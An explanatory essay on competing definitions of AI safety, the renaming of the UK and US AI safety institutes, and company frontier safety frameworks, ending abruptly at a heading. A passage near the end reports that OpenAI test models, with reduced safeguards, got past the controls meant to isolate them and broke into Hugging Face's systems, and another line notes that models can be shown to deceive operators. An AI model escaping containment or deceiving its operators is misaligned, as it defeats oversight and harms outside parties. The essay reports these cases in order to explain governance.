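# How institutions define "AI safety" and how safety claims can be tested and revised

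## What it means to call an AI system safe

AI safety is the effort to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. The phrase names a research field, but governments, AI companies, courts and testing organisations also use it when deciding which systems a company may release, what limits to put on them and what to tell the public. Those decisions depend on what the people making them mean by "safe", and their definitions differ.

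A safety claim is a statement that a system, a use of it or a restriction on it keeps harm to an acceptable level. Anyone can make one. A safety determination is a decision by a body with authority about whether something is safe enough, and it changes what people may do.

AI safety research began with worries about machines far more intelligent than people. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI as a possible cause of human extinction. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described problems that engineers could work on, such as systems that score well on a task without doing what their designers wanted. Albergotti (2024) reported in *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* that only a small group used the term for most of the following years. People who studied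 biased algorithms or surveillance thought of themselves as working in other fields. After ChatGPT appeared in 2022, the term came to cover all of this work, but researchers still don't agree on what it means. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) lists researchers' definitions, which range from a car never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen".

### The engineering definition

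Engineers had a more exact meaning well before this. ISO and IEC, which publish international technical standards, have a guide for the people who draft them. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable".

Harm is defined as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place, and every product has some.

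A safe product can still hurt someone. The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards. ISO/IEC calls this a misunderstanding, and its guide recommends avoiding the word where possible and naming the objective instead, for example "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet".

The assessor identifies the likely users, including vulnerable ones, then the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that the supplier did not intend but that ordinary human behaviour makes predictable. The assessor then identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the designer reduces it and the assessor evaluates it again, repeating the process until the risk is tolerable. Remedies follow a fixed order: removing the hazard from the design, then adding guards, then giving users information. Guards come after design because they can fail,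 and information comes last because people may not follow instructions. A chatbot's warning that it can make mistakes falls in the last category. The drafters must also check that reducing one risk does not create another intolerable one.

The tolerable level of risk needs review as technology and knowledge improve. The definition of safety has also changed. The first edition of the ISO/IEC guide defined it as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) defines AI safety in almost the same words, as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

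The addition of "use" is important because the same software for reading medical scans could be safe in one hospital and unsafe in another. Whether it harms patients depends on the scanner that supplies its images, whether doctors can spot its biases, and whether a short-staffed hospital has started to rely on it too heavily. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, an engineer whose work shaped the field of system safety, as saying that safety is "a system property, not a component property". Accidents usually come from parts interacting in ways nobody planned rather than from one broken part.

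In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this point against much current practice. Their best example is the phishing email, a message that tricks someone into opening a malicious link. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so the only way to make a model refuse all phishing is to make it refuse to write emails. They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, holds that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that finding the right place takes judgement in each case. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest. The phishing argument is also somewhat weaker now that chatbots have become agents, because a model that writes the email, builds the fake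 login page and sends everything has much more information for recognising phishing.

The engineering definition is also hard to apply to general-purpose models, because their makers don't sell them for a particular use. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) call traditional assessment "downstream" because it examines a system where people use it, such as a self-driving car on roads of a known layout. Work on the most capable general models is mostly "upstream". It examines whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb, whatever the application.

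Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can evaluate an AI system's risk without a stated setting, because the system has too many possible applications. Khlaaf proposes a method from self-driving cars, which is to specify the conditions in which the system should work and assess it against them.

### Safety, security and alignment

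Khlaaf distinguishes safety work, which keeps a system from harming its surroundings, from security work, which protects the system from hostile surroundings. Habli distinguishes them by intent, classing unintended harm as an accident and malicious harm as a security event. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) also limits safety to unintended harm, but notes that influential documents such as the International AI Safety Report use "safety" to cover every kind of risk from advanced AI.

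Developers train models to decline harmful requests. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (2024) acknowledges that this training reduces accidental harm. However, the training can fail against a person who is trying to defeat it, so a model's good record with ordinary users is weak evidence that it will resist attackers.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, adds that safety and security differ in who sets the standard, which bears more directly on governance. Safety is judged against the risk a society will tolerate, and security against a policy written by the system's owner. Security also tends to stop at a boundary around one component, and it has no natural finishing point against an adversary who keeps adapting. Singhal gives the example of a gun in a locked box, which is secure, whereas a society is safe when people do not shoot each other, which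 depends more on laws, training and norms than on the lock.

On this reading, most company safety frameworks, the published rules by which developers test their own models for severe dangers, provide security rather than safety. The developer picks the dangers, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own protections are sufficient. Singhal also points to Britain, which renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025. The engineers' own standard partly supports this criticism. ISO/IEC lets manufacturers assess the hazards of their own products, so self-assessment is normal, and it counts cost and the demands on a product among the factors that can set the tolerable level of risk. But its definition ties tolerable risk to the values of society, so a company that sets the level itself needs some reason to think that society agrees. Singhal's complaint concerns what the frameworks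 measure, and the paper leaves open whether they reduce harm.

Khlaaf treats alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue human values and goals, as a kind of system requirement, which states what the system should do. A safety requirement limits the harm that can follow even when the system does what it should. For a self-driving car, "move into the correct lane before a turn" is a system requirement. A car could meet it perfectly and still cause a crash, so the matching safety requirement forbids the car from crossing a lane boundary if that would force another road user travelling at a legal speed to brake, accelerate or swerve harder than a set limit.

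### Which harms count

The longest-running dispute is over how broadly to define AI safety. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the widest definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Under this definition, bias, misinformation and breaches of privacy belong to the field as much as terrorism or a loss of human control. The paper contrasts it with two narrower views, one that ties the field to catastrophes from future systems and one that makes it a branch of safety engineering.

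The best argument for counting hate speech as a safety problem is that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text they learned from contained both. A definition that covers only the bomb-making instructions separates researchers who study the same mechanism. The engineering definition has the opposite fault because it excludes philosophical work on whether an intelligent machine would have reasons to seek power, a question that few engineering methods can address.

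One worry is that catastrophic risks would get less attention in so broad a field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it reduced harm more than the alternatives, though they suspect it would not. Their reply assumes that someone can compare how much harm different projects prevent. Estimates of how much a project lowers the chance of a rare disaster are guesswork compared with a measured fall in biased decisions, and funders may well come to favour what they can measure. Someone who takes extinction seriously could therefore want a protected budget for work on catastrophic risks.

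*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) traces how the meaning of "safety" has changed rather than choosing a definition. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the expansion of ideas about harm. Bullying, for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, but later came to include single acts and behaviour among adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from engineers' core concerns of health, property and the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded to cover different kinds of harm, such as discrimination and human extinction, and milder harms, such as loneliness or low mood after long use of a chatbot.

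They see benefits in a wider notion of safety. It makes people look for kinds of damage that a chatbot can do and a boiler cannot, and it pushes developers to state which harms they have considered. The drawbacks are disputes within the field and the risk that the word "safety" may come to mean nothing in practice. They quote the philosopher John Tasioulas, who complained that the declaration from the 2023 AI summit in Britain had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

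Yudkowsky wants separate names for the work of keeping AI from killing everyone and the work of getting banks' AI to make fair loans. He told Albergotti that these are different projects and that it is wiser to think about different problems differently. The strongest reason to separate them is that they allow different kinds of evidence. A regulator can compare how applicants from different groups fared across thousands of a bank's past decisions, but there is no such record for human extinction. The two projects also require different expertise and face different politics. Albergotti reports a fear that disputes over diversity in AI-generated images would taint work on biological weapons risks, which neither party has a natural reason to oppose.

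Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave Albergotti the opposite history. She said safety had always been broad, both in academic research and in technology companies' trust-and-safety teams, and that the British government's new institute was narrowing it. History will not settle this disagreement, because by Fearnley and Habli's baseline, extinction and unfair lending are both later additions to the meaning of safety.

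*Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) calls safety a "boundary object", an idea loose enough for groups to cooperate on without agreeing what it means. That looseness becomes a problem when somebody has to apply the idea. The paper compares the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which covers discrimination, with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill about mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could meet the standard in either document and fail the one in the other.

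A broad definition of "AI safety" causes few problems for a research field and probably helps it. But a safety claim used to make a decision should name the harm, because otherwise each reader can assume it covers the one they care about. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on extinction risk, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes".

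### Six parts of a safety determination

A safety determination is easier to examine in parts. Suppose a company wants to release an assistant that answers the public's questions about medicines.

1. Who decides? It could be the company, a regulator, a court or a large customer.
2. What does the decision protect? Patients' health is the obvious answer, but privacy or equal treatment could be in it as well. Habli would add "unacceptable to whom", since the people who carry a risk are often not the ones who profit from it.
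3. What level of risk is tolerable? One possible standard is "no worse than a pharmacist on the telephone". *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness and safety in AI, argues that each sector needs thresholds of its own, because the harms differ in kind and severity.
4. What evidence is enough? The company might offer test results, records of past incidents or a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.
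5. What control follows? The decision-maker might allow release, allow it with a filter, restrict the assistant to pharmacists or forbid it.
6. Who can challenge the decision, and can a challenge change it? A patient, a rival company and an outside researcher may all have reason to, and none of them may have the means.

People who argue about whether a system is safe are often answering different questions from this list. Yudkowsky and Nelson disagree about what to protect, and Singhal objects to who decides and who sets the tolerable level, so more test results would not change either argument.

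### Ten thousand tests without a failure

The company now runs 10,000 tests on its medicines assistant, counting any dangerous answer as a failure, and finds no failures. How much has the company learned about the assistant's safety?

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of passing 10,000 tests in a row is (1 − p)^10,000. That chance is about 5% when p is 3 in 10,000, and smaller for any higher rate. So 3 in 10,000 is the 95% upper bound, because a system with a higher rate would have failed at least one test at least 95% of the time. When no test fails, dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same bound. If the public sends the assistant a million similar requests a day, the results are compatible with up to about 300 dangerous answers a day.

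That figure is an upper bound, and the true rate may be zero. But an assistant that fails once in 10,000 requests has a 37% chance of passing every test, and it would then give about 100 dangerous answers a day.

The calculation is valid only if the tests are independent of each other and come from the same mix of requests that real users send. Both conditions are hard to meet. Suppose the company wrote 100 questions and reworded each one 100 times. If the assistant handles every rewording of a question alike, the company has run only 100 independent tests, and the ceiling rises to about 3%, or 30,000 in a million requests. The grading must also be accurate. If the graders miss half of the dangerous answers, the original ceiling doubles from 300 to 600 a day.

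Khlaaf gives a more fundamental reason to be cautious about the company's figure. Hardware parts wear out more or less at random, so engineers can measure a failure rate and rely on it. Software failures are systematic, because a design flaw produces the same fault whenever the right conditions arise. The only randomness in the company's figure comes from which requests the system happens to receive, so the rate no longer applies when the requests change.

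Several stronger claims that the company might like to make do not follow from its tests:

- "Dangerous answers are vanishingly rare." To bring the ceiling down to one a day, the company would need about three million clean tests.
- "It is safe for children." If 1 in 100 of the test questions came from children, the company has 100 tests of that group and a ceiling of about 3% for them. All 300 of the day's possible failures could fall on children.
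- "It withstands attack." An attacker does not draw requests at random. One who finds a single wording that works can send it all day.
- "The new version is safe too." The tests were of the old one.
- "The risk is tolerable." The count does not separate a slightly wrong dose from a fatal one, and no number of tests can show how many of either a society should accept.

### When a label ends the debate

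A label can also take a decision out of ordinary argument. The standard account of how this happens is securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver developed in Copenhagen in the 1990s and set out with Jaap de Wilde in a 1998 book, *Security*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) summarises it. In this theory, most public issues are political, meaning that people argue over them and governments handle them under the usual rules. An issue becomes securitised when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, such as a state or a nation, and the relevant audience accepts this. Emergency measures that would otherwise have met resistance then become legitimate. Until the audience accepts the declaration, it is only a "securitising move", which may fail.

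The theory treats the declaration as a speech act, an utterance that performs an action, as "I do" does at a wedding. Critical Legal Thinking gives the example of road deaths, which outnumber deaths from terrorism every year. Societies tolerate road deaths, but since 2001 governments have used deaths from terrorism to justify mass surveillance and war.

Wang sees something similar in AI policy. On Wang's reading, American controls on advanced chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but describing that competition as an AI cold war lets people treat the controls as a safety measure too. The discussion then leaves out the possibility that the rivalry itself adds to the danger.

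Securitisation theory describes how someone presents a threat and how an audience responds, but not whether the threat is real, a limit its users sometimes forget. Some critics of the Copenhagen School hold that the climate crisis is so dire that governments ought to securitise it, and a person convinced that AI could kill millions might say the same of AI. Showing that a ministry or a company has securitised an AI risk therefore does not show that the risk is unfounded. One still has to examine the evidence for the danger and whether the measure fits it, since a real threat can attract a useless or self-serving response. Securitisation does change the last item on the list of six by making challenge harder, sometimes for good reason, and errors in the other five can then last longer.

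Safety-washing is the practice of making a product look safe, or a company look devoted to safety, when it is not. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the term for what developers do when they talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Fearnley and Habli use it for presenting general gains in a model's abilities as advances in safety.

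## The British and American AI safety institutes change their names

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. The day before joining it, the American vice president, Kamala Harris, gave a speech at the US embassy in London. A White House briefing note lists "Defining AI Safety" as the first of the speech's goals (American Presidency Project, 2023). In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Harris (2023) accepted that AI-designed bioweapons could endanger humanity. She then asked whether it is not also "existential" for a pensioner to lose his health plan because of a faulty algorithm, or for a young father to be imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She said AI safety had to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals and communities. She also announced a US AI Safety Institute,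 which would write standards for testing AI models.

Two weeks later Brian Chen, policy director of the research organisation Data & Society, objected to the word "safety" itself. In *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, Chen (2023) argued that a longer list of harms does not help much if "safety" limits what anyone can propose to do about them. Chen drew a parallel from the work of the political scientist Naomi Murakawa. In the 1940s the Truman administration promised Black Americans safety from "lawless violence", meaning white mobs. Murakawa argues that this made lawful violence by the state look legitimate, so reformers worked on improving police procedure while the prison population grew. Chen feared that people who object to employers using AI to monitor their workers would similarly end up with an audit of the monitoring.

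This is an analogy, and an audit does not stop a legislature from banning something. But Chen was right to separate the harms a definition covers from the remedies it allows. By the middle of 2025 both governments had published new priorities for their institutes, and neither list included even an audit for bias, which was in one respect worse than Chen had feared.

### Britain replaces "safety" with "security"

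The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced the British institute on 26 October 2023 (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). British documents from that autumn differ on what the institute would work on. The UK government's introduction to the summit, *AI Safety Summit*, concentrated on misuse and loss of control, and left bias and misinformation mainly to other forums. The launch statement quoted in Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* promised work on "all the risks", including bias and misinformation.

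The fullest account is the founding policy paper from the science and technology department, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023). It planned early tests in four areas:

- abilities that help criminals and attackers, such as skill in hacking or in biology and chemistry
- effects on society, including biased outputs, discrimination, privacy harms and manipulation
- the strength of a system's safeguards
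- loss of human control

DSIT wrote that "both AI safety and security are in scope". The institute would not regulate anyone, certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a release. Ministers decide which dangers it tests for, and companies and other officials then use its findings.

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government that followed, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse as the institute's concerns. It said that a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, and that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". But Kyle also said the institute's work "won't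 change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

Kyle went further in a written statement on 24 February, which the UK Parliament published as *AI Security Institute* (2025). He told members that the new name better reflected priorities the team had "always focussed on". That may fairly describe how the staff spent their time, since the 2023 paper set out only what early tests would "likely cover", but it does not fairly describe the written mandate, which had included bias and discrimination. The 2023 plan never listed freedom of speech, however, and its nearest items were disinformation and persuasion.

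Kyle (2025) gave his reasons the same day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chaired the House of Commons science committee. He wrote that AI abilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over the previous 18 months, and that the change matched what the public expected of such a body, though he offered no evidence for the claim about the public. He had also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". Open models were already in scope in 2023, so only the emphasis on foreign models was new. He kept loss of control among the institute's concerns, though the new name doesn't make this obvious, and warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from the people misusing them.

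Kyle said that other parts of his department dealt with bias, through a competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through work on AI assurance. Dividing the work this way is a reasonable defence of the institute's narrow remit if the other teams can do the job. But the institute's great advantage is that companies let it test models before release, and Kyle did not offer the teams working on bias the same access.

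In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute also criticised the British institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which it took as a sign that the government was turning towards military uses of advanced AI. The partnership's announced task was the narrower one of assessing the risks that these models pose. The same press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to explore using AI in public services. This agreement is a better reason for concern about the institute's independence. A different government unit negotiated it, but it made the government a possible customer of a company whose models its own institute tests.

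### The American institute drops the word

The US AI Safety Institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Department of Commerce. Its May 2024 strategy, announced in NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety*, started from the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". It aimed to advance the science of AI safety, spread good practice and coordinate with others. According to *Trump ai safety institute name mission change*, a news article reposted by techyes, the institute also signed memorandums with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before release. In early 2025 the institute published draft guidelines on risks such as biological weapons.

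On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). His reason, given in the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), was that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that these standards would no longer limit innovators. That evening, according to the Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), he told an industry audience that people would go to the centre "voluntarily".

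Lutnick gave no example of a standard that had censored anyone. The institute's arrangements with companies were already voluntary and remained so. Carvao (2025), writing the next day, called the statement's language somewhat contradictory because it combined freeing innovators from national security standards with a promise to hold them to such standards. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the "core mission under a new name".

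Most of the testing work supports MacKenzie's view. The centre would still make agreements with developers and evaluate their models for dangerous abilities. But it also acquired tasks that have little to do with safety in any usual sense, such as resisting "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and securing American dominance of international AI standards. These tasks can conflict with testing if an official must show that a model is dangerous and also argue abroad against regulating it.

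The Commerce Department told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The list omits bias in lending or hiring, which is easier to demonstrate than an AI-assisted chemical attack, so the department chose its examples by type of harm rather than by how easily each risk can be demonstrated. The list also omits loss of control, although testers can demonstrate experimentally that a model deceives its operators.

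| Subject | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and discrimination | In the 2023 plan, excluded in 2025 | In Harris's definition of safety, absent from the 2025 tasks |
| Free expression | Not in the 2023 plan, expressly excluded in 2025 | Cited in 2025 as a reason for the change |
| Crime | Cybercrime in 2023; a team for wider criminal misuse in 2025 | No separate task |
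| Weapons and cyberattacks | Before and after | Biological weapons before; biological, chemical and cyber risks after |
| Foreign models | Instruction in 2025 to test models of any origin | Tasks in 2025 to assess adversaries' models and look for hidden backdoors |
| Loss of control | Before and after | Not named in 2025 |
| Access to companies' models | Voluntary before and after | Voluntary before and after |

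### What the institutes do in late 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute still tests models and publishes results. It reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The recent open models in the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are Chinese, so the testers have acted on Kyle's instruction about foreign models. The institute has also signed a new research agreement with Google DeepMind and published a large study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people. Persuasion was one of the "societal impacts" in the 2023 plan, so at least part of the wider programme continued after the name change.

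In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. They warn that its access to models is under threat because it has no legal power to make companies share them.

In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the science and technology department. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* assigned the institute to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and work on misinformation to the culture department. It did not specify a department for the work on bias. The breakup came 17 months after Kyle had defended the institute's narrower remit by pointing to other teams in his department.

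The head of the American centre, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader, that its staff were reporting to the White House and that it had stopped publishing its research. The centre has continued to work, and in October Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks made in partnership with it to help government agencies judge models. The centre's abbreviation has an extra S in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), so the name seems to have changed again.

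The end of publication probably matters more than either name. Both bodies now answer to offices close to the head of government, which could put political pressure on their findings. Outsiders can look for signs of that pressure in the British institute's published results, but they have much less published evidence to examine from the American centre.

### Official texts and what "safety" means in them

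Two studies of official language help to explain why the names proved so easy to change. The larger, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compares policy documents from the EU, the US and China between 2023 and 2025, including the EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The authors moved a window of 15 words through each set of texts and recorded which terms appeared together. They then scored each pair:

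NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both terms. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as expected by chance, and a score of 1 means they always appear together.

In the EU texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" is "health", at 0.52. In the American texts it is "robustness", at 0.38, followed by "reliability". In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, is "stability", at 0.24. Guo and Zhang also looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours, which they treat as a sign of where power is exercised. These were certification procedures in the EU, sectors such as education and employment in the US, and generated content and its labelling in China. They conclude that the three governments use the same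 vocabulary to regulate different things: the EU regulates a product to certify, the US a system to make reliable, and China a service that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and doubt that technical adjustments can overcome it.

The European result is well supported, since "health" appears in 975 windows and 715 of those also contain "safety". The American result has much less evidence behind it. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows, 14 of them shared with "safety". A word that occurs once in a text falls into 15 successive windows, so a single mention right beside "safety" would produce these counts. "Reliability" also appears in 15 windows and shares 12 with "safety", which fits one mention three words away. The finding that Americans understand safety as technical performance may therefore rest on one sentence. "Harm" shares 147 windows with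 "safety" but scores only 0.18, because the formula favors rare words that mostly appear near "safety".

Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts may differ from what officials do. The renamings are a good example, though they run in the opposite direction from the study's main finding. In 2023 Britain and the US had institutes with the same name but somewhat different ideas of what it covered. Since 2025 the British institute has had "Security" in its name and the American one "Standards and Innovation", but both test whether AI can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

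In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) studied how American speakers present AI as a security matter. They coded 25 "speech acts", including government reports, scientists' statements and press articles, and found two patterns in the government texts. Threat-based language names an enemy, stresses urgency and justifies exceptional measures. Risk-based language describes possible harms without a clear enemy and leads to monitoring and regulation. In Biden's order, regulation accounts for 20.3% of the coded passages and militarisation for 1.6%. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on AI, which refers to China 696 times, regulation accounts for 3.3% and militarisation for 10.7%.

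The authors suspect that the party in power affects the choice of language, but they call this inconclusive because they found too few relevant references for a full comparison. They prefer risk-based language because it favours lasting and cooperative policies. They also point out that measures taken against an enemy can protect everyone. For example, if the US made AI companies stop China from copying their most advanced models, terrorists would also find those models harder to obtain.

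Their texts predate both renamings, but the distinction fits both cases well. Kyle described a threat from people who would use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life", and Lutnick's department described one from adversaries and "malign foreign influence". The accompanying measures, however, were tests, research and voluntary agreements, which are the ordinary tools of risk management. Neither Kyle nor Lutnick asked for emergency powers, so in securitisation theory's terms the new language changed the institutes' priorities without taking them outside normal politics.

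### Who could have contested the changes

The people with the most reason to object were those affected by the harms dropped from the list. *Global Cooperation and Leadership on AI Safety* (Tewari and Hickok, 2026) describes a February 2026 meeting where many participants, particularly from the Global South, said that safety was first of all about harms already happening, such as discrimination and misinformation. They had no procedure for telling either institute this. Neither government announced a consultation before changing its institute's name.

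British ministers had created the institute by announcement and could rename it the same way. No Act of Parliament had set its remit, so nobody could claim that the new remit broke the law. Parliament received Kyle's written explanation ten days after the speech. Onwurah's committee could question him and publish criticism, but it could not reverse the decision. AI companies were in a stronger position than Parliament, because a developer that disliked the institute's tests could stop sharing its models.

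The American change was also an executive decision, which Lutnick announced "under the direction of President Trump". Congress could have overruled it by passing a law, and it has begun to consider one. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the House science committee advanced a bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise its funding. The bill still has to pass both chambers. If Congress writes the centre's tasks into a statute, later commerce secretaries will not be able to remove any of them on their own authority. If the statute also limits the centre to a list of tasks that omits bias, adding bias back would take an act of Congress too.

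## Company safety frameworks and how they are revised

The British and American institutes can test a model before its release, but neither can block the release. The developer decides whether to release the model, under rules it has written itself and published as a safety framework. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with such frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

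### From a capability threshold to a decision

In a safety framework, a company promises that if a model reaches stated levels of dangerous ability, called capability thresholds, the company will add safeguards before going further.

Companies set different thresholds for dangerous capabilities. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold at models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) sets its threshold at models that help attackers with low to medium resources cause additional harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model at the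 High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. At the Critical level, it must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

Google calls its tests "early warning evaluations" and runs them before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, since an attacker might do the same. Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below the level it considers dangerous, because a model can improve before the next full assessment. When a model passes the alert threshold, Google draws up a response plan. The plan usually adds safeguards, but Google may instead move the alert threshold if it judges the model is still far from the dangerous level.

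Companies make misuse harder with deployment safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, monitoring its use and closing abusive accounts. Security measures protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because anyone who steals them can remove the other safeguards.

The company then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to help it keep to its public mission. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the evidence and, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy". OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee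 oversees the decision. Google leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function", without naming a person or committee.

Anthropic gives its employees some means of challenging these decisions. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and at least 200 of them see its unredacted risk reports. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were right. People outside the company whom a bad release might harm have no comparable way to challenge these decisions.

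OpenAI's Astra model strained this process in 2026. In August the company said Astra might have reached the Critical level for hacking, and *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that it had. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

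By then OpenAI's tests had caused an incident. The company had reduced the safeguards on some unreleased models to measure their full hacking ability. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explained that the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that nobody had switched on monitoring for the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

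A rule that adds protection at a threshold leaves a gap here, because the company has to run the dangerous test before it knows that the threshold applies. OpenAI responded by requiring monitoring whenever it uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its more capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs and is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI also announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such training run on a frontier model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release.

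### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%, three times the median. This is evidence against the complaint that the standard is impossibly high for a young industry, because at least one company has already made each of those commitments. The gap is largest in governance, where the combined best practices would score 75% and the median is 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

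All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining how much risk the company would tolerate. The companies used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. Most frameworks also scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet listed. Stelling and colleagues concluded that the frameworks are more useful to companies internally than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

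The authors work at SaferAI, and they measured companies against an ideal from an earlier paper whose lead author also co-wrote this one, so another group might weight the criteria differently. They scored whether a commitment appeared in the text, but a company can do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic and Google have since replaced their frameworks, so their scores describe documents that no longer apply.

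### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

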